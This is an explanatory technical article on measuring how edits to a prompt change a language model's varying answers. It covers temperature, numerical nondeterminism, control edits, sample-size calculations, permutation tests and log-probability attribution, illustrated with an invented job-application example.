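# Tracing how a prompt influences the answers of a language model whose answers vary, and checking the result

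## What influence means when the same prompt gives different answers

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text and produces more text, such as an answer to a question, a summary of a document or a recommendation. People who use one often want to know which parts of the input influenced the output. For example, a developer may want to know whether an instruction had any effect, and an auditor may want to know whether a detail that should have been irrelevant made a difference. An attribution scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the output.

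One way to look for influence is to change part of the input, run the program again and compare the outputs. This works for most software, which returns the same output whenever it receives the same input. Language models usually don't, which makes the comparison much harder to interpret because the answer might have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same.

In an invented example, an employer gives a model a ten-sentence job application and asks it to recommend either an interview or a rejection, with reasons. Over many runs of the same prompt, the model recommends an interview 70% of the time. After one run that recommends an interview, somebody deletes the fourth sentence, which describes the applicant's volunteer work, and runs the model once more. This time it recommends a rejection. The change doesn't show that the sentence had been helping the applicant, because the model also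 recommends a rejection in 30% of runs with the sentence included.

But two runs of the unedited prompt disagree quite often as well. Either the first recommends an interview and the second a rejection, or the other way round:

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%

Now suppose that deleting the sentence lowers the interview rate from 70% to 50%, a large effect. The chance that one answer from before the edit differs from one after it is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 50%, compared with 42% if the deletion has no effect. A matching pair is no more informative, since its chance is 50% with the effect and 58% without it. To judge an edit, one has to know the baseline variation, meaning how much the answers differ between runs of the original prompt, and then compare many runs from before the edit with many from after it, using a statistical test.

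### From tokens to a distribution of answers

A model does not produce an answer in one go. It works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, and it produces them one at a time. Its input at each step is the context: instructions, documents, earlier conversation, the results of any tools, and whatever part of the answer already exists. From the context the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a likelier token, but logits can be negative and do not add up to one, so a formula known as softmax turns them into probabilities:

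pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user or the service sets. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, works through a toy case with four candidate tokens, each standing for a customer support action.

| Candidate token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
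|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The logits are the same in every column. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading candidate and a high one spreads it out, without changing the ranking.

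The software then picks a token, normally by sampling. It lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number, and takes the token whose segment contains that number. At T = 1, any number below 0.637 gives "look up the order", and a number between 0.637 and 0.839 gives "escalate the case". Many services first discard unlikely candidates. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The chosen token is added to the context, the model computes new logits, and the cycle repeats, so one different token early on changes the context for every token after it.

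The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. These products become tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead, which gives the answer's log-probability. A particular wording can be rare even when each of its tokens is likely. For example, an answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a log-probability of about −10.5 and turns up roughly once in 38,000 runs.

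The output distribution is the set of all answers a model can give to a prompt, each with its probability. It is too large to write out in full. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens. An analyst can instead sort the answers into groups that matter for the question being studied. In the job example, the 70% is the total probability of all answers that recommend an interview, however they word it. The analyst estimates it by running the prompt many times and counting how many answers recommend one.

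This distribution depends on both the model and its settings. Suppose the recommendation depends on a single token, and at T = 1 "interview" has probability 0.70 and "reject" 0.30. Halving the temperature squares the odds of 7 to 3, which raises the interview rate to about 84%. Two runs now disagree only 26% of the time, although the prompt is the same. A finding about influence therefore holds for the temperature at which it was measured.

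### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee one answer

In practice, answers still vary when sampling is turned off, because computers do not do exact arithmetic. Setting the temperature T to 0 turns sampling off. The softmax formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software takes the most probable token every time instead, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, and in exact arithmetic it would always give the same answer to the same prompt.

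The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because floating-point numbers, the format in which models calculate, keep only a limited number of significant digits. With three digits, 1230 + 4 is 1234, which the machine stores as 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If the two fours are added first, the sum is 1230 + 8 = 1238, which is stored as 1240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an example in which eight numbers, added in 10,000 random orders, produced 102 different sums.

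A common explanation for why the order of addition changes between runs is that graphics processors (GPUs) run many calculations at once and add each result to the sum as it finishes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives roughly this explanation, attributing the order of operations to thread scheduling. Thinking Machines Lab disputes it. Its engineers repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got the same result to the last bit every time. They also point out that the calculations a model performs when generating text hardly ever use the kind of addition in which finishing order matters.

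Thinking Machines Lab attributes the differing answers to batching. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together. When the batch is large, each processor core can add up one row of numbers from start to finish. When it is small, that method would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and adds the partial results at the end. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. No information leaks from one user's request into another's, and the server as a whole is deterministic in the sense that the same complete set of requests gives the same results, but a single user cannot see or control the other requests. The lab calls the missing property batch invariance, which means that a request gives the same result whatever the size of its batch.

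The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the engineers replaced the relevant routines with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 texts were identical.

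Differences in wording may be harmless, but a change of hardware or batch size can also affect whether a model's answers are correct. Yuan and colleagues ran four open models under greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The largest variation came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation across configurations was about 9 percentage points for its accuracy and about 9,000 tokens for the length of its answers. That test has only 30 problems, so a single changed answer moves the score by more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation in accuracy was about 1 point. Even so, more than 90% of the examples in the larger set produced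 different text in at least some of the BF16 configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps far more digits.

Length explains much of the variation. Models without long written reasoning varied much less in the same experiment, by a couple of hundred tokens at most on the competition problems. Each additional token is another chance for two candidates to be almost tied. Yuan and colleagues show one such place, where "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one configuration, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Because greedy decoding always picks the leading candidate, even that tiny lead produces a different word, and the reasoning continues from that word.

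Token probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly change when the same prompt is run alongside different prompts. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities instead of comparing finished texts, repeating each measurement 50 times with a fresh random set of other prompts in the batch. Most of the probabilities they tracked stayed almost constant, and the sizeable changes were between about 0.2 and 0.8 (their abstract gives a wider range, 0.1 to 0.9). The softmax formula explains this pattern, because the logits shifted by about the same amount whatever the token's probability. With two candidate tokens, a small change in the gap between their logits changes the probability p of one of them by about p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.16 when p is 0.2 or 0.8, and about 0.01 when p is 0.01. The pattern was much the same across four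 models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and four kinds of processor, and model size made little difference within one family.

Fu and colleagues saw more variation with larger batches, but Yuan and colleagues saw more with smaller ones. One experiment used a single GPU and changed the neighbouring prompts, while the other used several GPUs and changed the hardware, so these results don't justify relying on a particular batch size to keep variation low.

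In the job application example, if the recommendation depends on one token with a probability of 0.70, it is in the range where numerical noise moves probabilities most. Even so, a disturbance of 0.1 in the logit gap would shift the interview rate by only about two points and barely change the 42%. With sampling on, the randomness from sampling is therefore much larger than the numerical noise. With sampling off, rounding can't overturn a 70 to 30 lead at that token. But if the model writes its reasons first, rounding can flip a near-tie in, say, the second sentence, and the reasoning that follows can lead to a different recommendation.

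Averaging over sampled runs does not entirely remove numerical effects. Yuan and colleagues report that average accuracy at a temperature of 0.7 still varied between configurations, which they attribute mostly to limited precision. That explanation seems too strong for the reasoning models on the competition problems, because their averages also varied in the more precise FP32 format, in one case by more than in BF16. Sampling error probably accounts for a good part of that variation.

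### What deterministic serving fixes, and what it leaves

Engineers can remove the numerical variation by forcing every sum into the same order whatever the batch size. This slows the software, because it can no longer choose the fastest method for each situation. Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts in the ordinary way, 55 seconds with its first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar mode in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. In the accompanying test, every prompt produced only one distinct output in deterministic mode, including a text excerpt that had produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials under normal serving. At the time, the mode did not yet cover mixture-of-experts models,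 which use only some of their weights for each token, or models spread over more than two GPUs. Calculating in FP32 instead makes differences rare but does not rule them out, and Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles both memory and running time compared with BF16.

SGLang's deterministic mode also works with sampling on. The user supplies a seed, a number from which the software derives all its pseudo-random numbers, and the same prompt with the same seed then gives the same answer at any given temperature. This is useful for debugging and for showing afterwards how an answer came about. Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial providers of hosted models accept a seed but promise only their best effort to reproduce an answer, since the systems behind the service can change.

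Fixing the seed does not make the answer representative. If the employer runs the prompt a thousand times with one seed, the same draw is repeated each time, so all the recommendations are identical and the baseline variation appears to be zero. With a hundred different seeds, about 70 runs would recommend an interview and 30 a rejection, as before. An analyst who deletes a sentence under the fixed seed and sees the recommendation flip can be sure that the deletion flipped it for that seed. Under another seed, the same deletion might do nothing or flip the recommendation the other way. Even an extra space, which has no bearing on the applicant, slightly changes the logits and may flip a run that was already close to the boundary between the two recommendations.

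Setting the temperature to 0, which makes decoding greedy, also distorts the measured influence of a prompt. When the recommendation depends on one token, greedy decoding turns an interview rate of 70% into 100%. An edit that lowers the rate to 55% then seems to have no effect, while an edit that takes it from 51% to 49% seems to reverse the recommendation. When the recommendation depends on several tokens, the greedy answer may not even be the majority answer. Suppose the model opens its assessment in one of three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The most likely opening leads to an interview 25% of the time, and the other two always do. The interview rate is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 70%, but greedy decoding picks the most likely opening and then its more likely ending, so it rejects the applicant on every run.

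Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a language model defines a distribution over answers, so an evaluation that looks at a single canonical answer hides both what the model can do and how it can fail. They distinguish bitwise determinism (identical output every time) from distributional reproducibility (stable frequencies of the different answers) and semantic stability (the same meaning in varying words). Their slogan that deterministic inference "kills" is overstated, because an analyst can use deterministic serving and still run a hundred seeds. But the distinction is still the right one for studying influence, because deterministic serving provides bitwise determinism, while a claim that a sentence affects an applicant's chances requires distributional reproducibility.

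### Three questions about one edit

"Did the volunteer work matter?" can mean at least three things, and people often answer one while thinking they have answered another. Here, x is the original prompt and x′ is the same prompt without the sentence about the volunteer work.

The question can be about the distribution, meaning whether the deletion changes how often the model recommends an interview. To find out, we compare P(interview | x) with P(interview | x′), which might be 70% and 55%. An employer would ask this before deciding whether to let applicants mention volunteer work at all. Answering it takes enough runs of both versions of the prompt, but no access to the model's internals.

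It can also concern one recorded answer, a text that the model actually gave and that the analyst now holds fixed. Call it y. The analyst generates nothing new but has the model compute the probability of exactly this text under both prompts, and takes the difference

log P(y | x) − log P(y | x′)

This calculation involves no sampling, although a little numerical noise remains. It requires the model's token probabilities, which many services do not provide. The result depends heavily on the answer's wording. Suppose the recorded answer recommends an interview and praises the volunteer work. Removing the sentence from the prompt might lower the answer's log-probability from −40 to −46, making that exact text about 400 times less likely. The model may still recommend an interview in 70% of runs but give other reasons. The interview rate can also change while the recorded answer stays equally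 likely, because probability shifts among other answers.

The rejected applicant is likely to ask instead whether this particular run would have ended differently. Answering that requires a counterfactual, which is what the run would have produced with a different prompt but the same randomness. Hydari and Iqbal provide the formal basis for this by describing the output in two ways. It is a draw from a distribution when the random numbers are not fixed, and a deterministic function of its inputs once the random numbers, the model, the context and the numerical conditions are fixed. One can then change the prompt while keeping the same random numbers.

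In the simplest version of the job example, one token decides the outcome, and a single random number u between 0 and 1 determines which token is chosen. With the full application, the model recommends an interview whenever u is below 0.70. Without the sentence about volunteer work, it does so whenever u is below 0.55. A run with u = 0.30 ends in an interview either way, but a run with u = 0.60 changes from interview to rejection when the sentence is deleted. Deleting the sentence therefore changes the outcome of 15% of all runs, or about 21% of those that had recommended an interview. The sentence made no difference to the outcome of the other runs, even though deleting it lowers the overall probability of an interview from 70% to 55%.

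With longer answers, the two questions are even less closely related, because an edit can change which random numbers lead to which recommendation. For example, the model might reject a candidate when u is 0.70 or higher before an edit, and when u is below 0.30 after it. The interview rate is 70% both times, so comparing rates would show no effect however many runs were made, yet 60% of individual runs have changed their outcome. How often this happens in a real model depends on how the software uses random numbers to choose tokens, and an analyst can find out only by replaying runs with the same random numbers.

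## Testing whether a change to the prompt changes the answers

To find out whether an edit changes how often a model gives a certain answer, an analyst needs many runs of both prompts but does not have to replay any of them. The analyst first chooses the edit and a control edit that should make no difference. The analyst then measures the baseline variation, chooses which feature of the answers to compare, samples both prompts, runs a statistical test, and reports the size of the difference with its uncertainty. The choices should be final before the results come in, because an analyst who tries several edits and measures after seeing the answers will eventually find a combination that looks significant.

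### The edit and its control

Deleting the sentence about volunteer work removes a fact about the applicant, but it also shortens the prompt and puts two previously separate sentences next to each other. If the interview rate falls, any of these changes could be responsible. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call such an edit a compound treatment, because it combines the fact of interest with one particular way of wording it. They recommend also making an edit that keeps the meaning, such as a paraphrase, and testing whether the edit of interest changes the answers more than the paraphrase does.

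The study took 919 multiple-choice questions about patients from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and kept only questions where the patient's gender has no bearing on the diagnosis. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers of a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. As a control, paraphrasing one randomly chosen sentence changed 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. For a 70-billion-parameter model the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. Without the control, the 14.9% would have looked like evidence that gender alters about one diagnosis in seven.

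The control should change about as much text as the edit does. When Yang and colleagues used paraphrases that changed 60% of the tokens instead of 5%, the share of changed answers on one yes/no question rose from 6% to 14%. They therefore had another model produce paraphrases until the share of changed tokens came within half a percentage point of the target, giving up after 50 attempts. In the job example, the deleted sentence makes up roughly a tenth of the application, so moving a comma would be too weak a control. Rewording a sentence of similar length, or replacing the deleted sentence with an irrelevant one of the same length, would be better.

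Comparing an edited prompt with repeated sampling of the original is not enough to show that the edit's meaning changed the answers, because a paraphrase might change them as much. An earlier study had found that changes of gender and writing style influenced the treatment decisions of language models more than those of human experts. Yang and colleagues used two Llama models to repeat the analysis on 100 patient descriptions. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling of the same prompt did, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was not significantly larger than a paraphrase's. Across all their measures, only 5 of 120 comparisons with the paraphrase were significant, and all five involved adding exclamations and other expressive language for the smaller model.

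The method can still find strong effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, while making the patient a year older had little or no effect. But with only 100 patients, the comparison could easily miss moderate effects. Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, so an edit needs an even larger effect to stand out from them. An edit that changes the answers no more than its control does may still have an effect of its own, but that experiment can't distinguish it from the effect of rewording.

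A single paraphrase is also a weak basis for comparison, since it may happen to change the interview rate a lot or hardly at all. With nineteen controls, if the deletion were just another edit of the same kind, it would have only a 1 in 20 chance of lowering the rate more than all nineteen did.

### What to compare

In the job example, the analyst can start by comparing the model's recommendations. If the model also rates the applicant from 1 to 10, the analyst can compare average ratings, which usually takes fewer runs because a rating carries more information than a yes or no. When there are more than two possible decisions, such as interview, reject or ask for more documents, the analyst can use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each decision's shares under the two prompts. With two possible decisions, this is the difference between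 the interview rates.

If the recommendation is a single token and the service provides token probabilities, the analyst can get the interview rate from them without sampling. Yang and colleagues found in simulations that measures based on these probabilities detected effects far more often than counts of changed answers. For example, a fall in probability from 95% to 85% leaves the most likely answer the same. This method does not work when the model writes its reasons first, because the probability of the recommendation then depends on which reasons it wrote.

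Free text is harder to compare. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models and found no shared idea of what counts as variation between texts. One had seen a model write stories with many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wondered whether to call them similar. An analyst has to decide which differences matter for the task. For the job application, two assessments that praise different qualities might count as the same if both recommend an interview, or as different if the employer passes the reasons on to the applicant.

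### How many runs a yes/no test needs

Two batches of runs with the same prompt will rarely have exactly the same interview rate. With a true rate of 70% and 356 runs in each batch, the difference between the batches has a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points, so one pair in twenty will differ by more than 6.7 points. To show an effect, an edit has to produce a larger difference than chance usually does.

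Two conventions determine the number of runs. A significance level of 5% means that an edit with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to have one. A power of 80% means that an effect of the stated size has an 80% chance of being detected. The usual formula for the number of runs per prompt is

n = [z₁ √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the interview rates before and after the edit, p̄ is their average, and z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution. For a test that looks for changes in either direction at these settings, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% then takes

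(1.96 × 0.675 + 0.84 × 0.671)² / 0.1² ≈ 356 runs per prompt.

The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs.

| Interview rate after the edit (70% before) | Runs per prompt for one edit | Runs per prompt for each of ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93 | 159 |
| 55% | 163 | 276 |
| 60% | 356 | 605 |
| 65% | 1,377 | 2,335 |

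Suppose the analyst runs both prompts 356 times, alternating between them in case a hosted model changes during the test. The model recommends an interview 249 times with the sentence and 214 times without it, so the rate falls from 69.9% to 60.1%. The standard test for two proportions gives a p-value of 0.006, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the deletion had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 3 to 17 percentage points. An analyst should always report the interval, because the employer cannot tell from the p-value alone whether the sentence raises the rate by 3 points or 17.

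### Testing all ten sentences

If the analyst deletes each of the ten sentences in turn and tests each deletion at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each deletion is tested at the 0.5% level. This raises z₁ to 2.81 and the number of runs needed to detect a ten-point fall to 605 per prompt. Testing ten edited prompts against one shared set of runs of the original takes 11 × 605 = 6,655 runs. The deletion in the example would no longer count as significant, because its p-value is 0.006.

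Every comparison uses the original prompt, so it helps to run that prompt more often than the others. With about 1,230 runs of the original and 390 of each edited version, the analyst gets the same power from about 5,100 runs in total. Running the original more often also reduces the risk that its rate comes out too high by chance, which would make all ten sentences seem to help the applicant.

Holm's method is a less strict correction with the same protection against false alarms. The analyst sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) uses this method when comparing the answers to altered versions of puzzles, with total variation distance as the measure.

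### Comparing answers in free text

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes distribution-based perturbation analysis, a test for free text that needs nothing from the model except its answers.

1. Sample k answers to the original prompt and k to the edited one.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.
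3. Collect the similarities between all pairs of original answers (P₀) and between every original answer and every edited one (P₁). With k = 20, this gives 190 similarities within the original set and 400 between the sets.
4. Measure how far apart these two collections are, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With M as the average of the two distributions, it equals ½ Σ P₀ log(P₀/M) + ½ Σ P₁ log(P₁/M). It is 0 for identical distributions and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 for distributions that do not overlap.
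5. Pool the 2k answers, split them at random into two new sets of k, and repeat steps 3 and 4. Do this B times and count how many of the random splits give a divergence at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (1 + count) / (1 + B).

This last step is a permutation test. If the edit had no effect, all 2k answers would come from the same distribution, so the real split between original and edited prompts should look like a random one. Shuffling the labels requires no further runs of the model, but the number of shuffles, B, must be large enough for the p-value to pass the corrected threshold of 0.005. With 99 shuffles, it cannot fall below 0.01.

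Shuffling the answers rather than the similarities is important because each answer contributes to many similarities. In the example with k = 20, there are 590 similarities but only 40 answers. One strange original answer lowers 19 similarities within its set and 20 between the sets. Shuffling the similarities would treat these as 39 separate observations, which would greatly overstate the evidence and make the p-values wrong.

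The procedure can miss some changes because it never compares the edited prompt's answers with one another. Suppose each answer is a yes/no recommendation on whether to interview someone, and two answers count as similar if they make the same recommendation. Let the interview rate be p before the edit and q after it. Two original answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and an original and an edited answer agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). These probabilities differ by (p − q)(2p − 1). When the rate falls from 70% to 60%, the difference is only 4 percentage points. When the original rate is 50%, the difference is zero whatever the edit does, so the test would have trouble detecting even an edit that made the model reject everybody. Yes/no answers can be compared without embeddings, but the same problem can occur with free text when the original answers fall into two equally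 common kinds.

Energy distance avoids this problem. It is twice the average distance between answers from different sets, minus the average distance between answers within each set. In the yes/no case it equals 2(p − q)², which is zero only if the rates p and q are the same.

A significant result from either measure shows that the answers changed, but somebody still has to read the answers to find out how. In experiments by Reif and colleagues, participants were better at judging which of two sets of texts was more diverse when they used a graph that merged the texts, but they identified specific differences between sets more accurately from a plain list.

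### What the persona experiments found

Rauba and colleagues tested their method by putting an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" in front of a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four other roles to change them. These are the divergences for three of the nine models, with † marking p-values below 0.05.

| Role | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B |
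|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Comedian | 0.32 † | 0.24 | 0.36 † |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26 † | 0.31 † |
| Reviewer for a machine learning conference | 0.28 † | 0.28 † | 0.30 † |
| Child | 0.27 | 0.33 † | 0.19 |

The paper concludes that the larger models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, behave as expected and the smaller ones do not. Its results only partly support this. For GPT-4, none of the medical roles had a significant effect, but only two of the other four roles did, and the robot had a lower score than any medical role. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, matched the expected pattern better than GPT-4 did. The full table contains 72 comparisons, so three or four would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if no role had any effect.

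Divergence scores stay above zero even when the edit does nothing, because two finite collections of similarities never match exactly. Roles without a significant effect still score about 0.2. A score of 0.28 is significant for GPT-4 but not for Mistral-7B, another model in the study. An analyst could make the scores easier to interpret by subtracting the average divergence of the random splits, which is the score to expect when the edit does nothing. The same problem affects the paper's rule for choosing k, in which the number of answers grows with the inverse square of the effect size. The rule works only if the effect size is zero when nothing has changed.

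Whether an effect is significant also depends on the distance measure and the embedding model. In a comparison of six distance measures, two of the eight roles had significant effects under the Jensen-Shannon divergence, while all eight, including the medical roles, did under all three versions of energy distance. In a comparison of embedding models, three roles had significant effects with OpenAI's ada-002, and all eight did with each of the three alternatives. Effect sizes were largely similar across those alternatives, ranging from 0.02 to 0.09 for the medical roles and from 0.23 to 0.48 for the comedian and the child.

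The most likely explanation is that almost any added instruction changes the answers a little, so a sensitive enough test will always detect a difference. A control edit helps here too. If the medical roles are the controls, the comedian and the child clearly stand out with all three alternatives, but the robot, at 0.04 to 0.05, does not.

The effects were also harder to detect in longer prompts. Rauba and colleagues varied the length from 100 to 900 tokens, and none of the eight roles had a significant effect at 800 or 900. The decline was not smooth, since three medical roles had significant effects at 600 tokens. The results cannot distinguish a loss of statistical power from a real decline in influence, because a short instruction may matter less in a long prompt.

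In another experiment, the models recommended treatment for patients at risk of heart disease, following England's NICE guidelines. Rauba and colleagues counted a significant result as a false positive if the edit should not have changed the advice, such as a new name for the patient, and as a true positive if it should have, such as a change in cholesterol that put the patient in a different risk group. Phi-3 did best when they allowed a false positive rate of 1%, and Mistral-7B did best at 5%. These rates depend on both the model and the test. If a model gives different advice to patients with different names, the test has correctly detected a difference, but the result still counts as a false positive.

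### Newer models

GPT-4 and the other models in these experiments are now several generations old. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared sets of answers from 26 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are newer but have also been overtaken. They put a neutral sentence on the same topic before each question. For example, they put a remark about tourists at an ancient castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They sampled 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, after finding that their estimates stabilised at about 20. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, has the same structure as energy distance, so it also accounts for the similarities within each set.

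To check that the sentences were neutral, Wu and colleagues counted correct answers to questions from a statistics test before and after adding them. The changes in this count centred on zero for each of the 26 models, but answers to individual questions shifted, and even the strongest models were not perfectly stable. An edit can therefore be neutral on average and still change the answer to the prompt an analyst cares about. For the job application, this means testing the control edits on that application rather than relying on their average effect elsewhere.

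### Swapping one word at a time

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025), from the group behind the persona experiments, adapts the group's test to score each word of a prompt. The method, called distribution-based sensitivity analysis, replaces a word with each of its nearest neighbours in meaning, samples answers to every altered prompt, and compares them with answers to the original using energy distance and a permutation test. The word's score is the average over its neighbours and over all the places where it occurs. The researchers had GPT-4 suggest synonyms, which worked better than neighbours from an older embedding method, and sampled 40 answers per prompt. Scoring 200 different words with three synonyms each would need 24,000 answers, plus 40 for the original.

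Swapping synonyms measures sensitivity to wording. If replacing "volunteer" with "helper" doesn't change the answers, the fact that the applicant volunteers may still matter a great deal. The swaps also differ in size. The paper's neighbours for "Defendant" include "Accused", which is close in meaning, and "Litigant", which is less close. The paper defines sensitivity as the change in the answers divided by the size of the swap, but its algorithm omits this division, so a word may score highly just because its synonyms are poor.

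The method averages the p-values, which can hide a clear effect. If one synonym has a p-value of 0.001 and two others have 0.5, the average is 0.33. An average of p-values is also not a valid p-value, although twice the average is.

Rauba and colleagues ranked the words of a medical prompt by their scores for each of seven models. The rankings for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had a correlation of only 0.14, where 1 would mean the same order, and the highest correlation between any two models was 0.44. Rauba and colleagues take this as evidence that the models rely on different words, but random error in the scores would also produce low correlations. Ranking the words twice with the same model would help distinguish the two explanations.

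### What a result licenses

In the same paper, none of the five highest-scoring words in a medical example had a significant effect, and Rauba and colleagues conclude that the model is stable. A non-significant test does not support that conclusion. Suppose the employer's analyst had run each version of the job prompt only 50 times and seen 35 interviews with the sentence and 30 without it. The p-value would be 0.29, but the confidence interval for the effect of removing the sentence would run from a 29-point fall in the interview rate to a 9-point rise. With only 50 runs of each version, the test would miss a true fall of ten points about four times in five.

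To show that a sentence has little influence, the analyst has to state in advance how large an effect would matter, then rule out effects that large. If a change of less than five percentage points is unimportant, the whole confidence interval for the difference, conventionally a 90% interval, must lie between −5 and +5. When the true rate is 70% for both prompts, about 1,440 runs of each give an 80% chance that the interval will fall within that range. The result applies only to deleting this one sentence. If another sentence contains the same information, deleting either one alone may change nothing.

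A significant result also applies only to the wording and application tested. If removing "She volunteers at a food bank" lowers the interview rate by ten points, "He helps out at a local charity" might still have a smaller effect, or none. More runs of the same two prompts make the estimate more precise but don't show how other wordings would affect the rate. An employer who wants to know whether volunteering matters would therefore learn more from twenty differently worded applications, each run 50 times with the fact and 50 times without it, than from a single application run 1,000 times each way.

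## Scoring parts of the prompt against one recorded answer

Testing all ten sentences of the job application by sampling takes about 5,100 runs, even with an efficient design. Finding out why the model gave one particular answer takes only eleven calculations and no sampling, because an analyst can hold that answer fixed and measure its probability with and without each sentence.

To get the answer's log-probability, the analyst feeds the model the prompt followed by the recorded answer. Since all the tokens are already known, the model can process them in parallel, in a single forward pass (one trip of the text through the network). The analyst then repeats the pass with a sentence missing and takes the difference:

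score of sentence i = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x without sentence i)

Here x is the prompt and y is the recorded answer. A positive score means the sentence made the answer more likely. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.7 means the sentence made the answer about twice as likely, and a score of 2.3 means about ten times as likely.

The probabilities should be calculated at the temperature used to generate the answer. If the service also discarded unlikely tokens through top-k or top-p sampling, it is simpler to leave that step out when scoring. Otherwise, if even one of the answer's tokens is outside the permitted set under the ablated prompt, the whole answer gets a probability of zero and the ablated sentence gets an infinite score.

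### What a fixed answer leaves out

This method avoids sampling, but its score also reflects the answer's exact wording, as in the earlier example about volunteer work. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a typical probability of 0.8, has a probability of 0.8²⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Nearly all the probability lies on other answers, including other ways of recommending an interview, and almost none of these affect the score.

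The log-probability is a sum over tokens, so the analyst can see which tokens produce a high score. In that example, deleting the sentence lowered the log-probability by 6. If the words "food bank" account for 5.8 of this, the score mainly reflects the model taking those words from that sentence. The remaining 0.2 is spread over the rest of the answer, including the recommendation.

One remedy is to score only the part of the answer that matters. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this by computing the probability of a chosen statement given the prompt and all the answer text before it. But that earlier text can hide the prompt's influence. In the paper's example, a model reads about a person born in 1990 and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second statement follows from the first, so removing the source from the prompt barely changes the second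 statement's probability. The same can happen when a model gives its reasons before recommending an interview. If the reasons already praise the volunteer work, the recommendation stays likely even without the sentence about it in the application.

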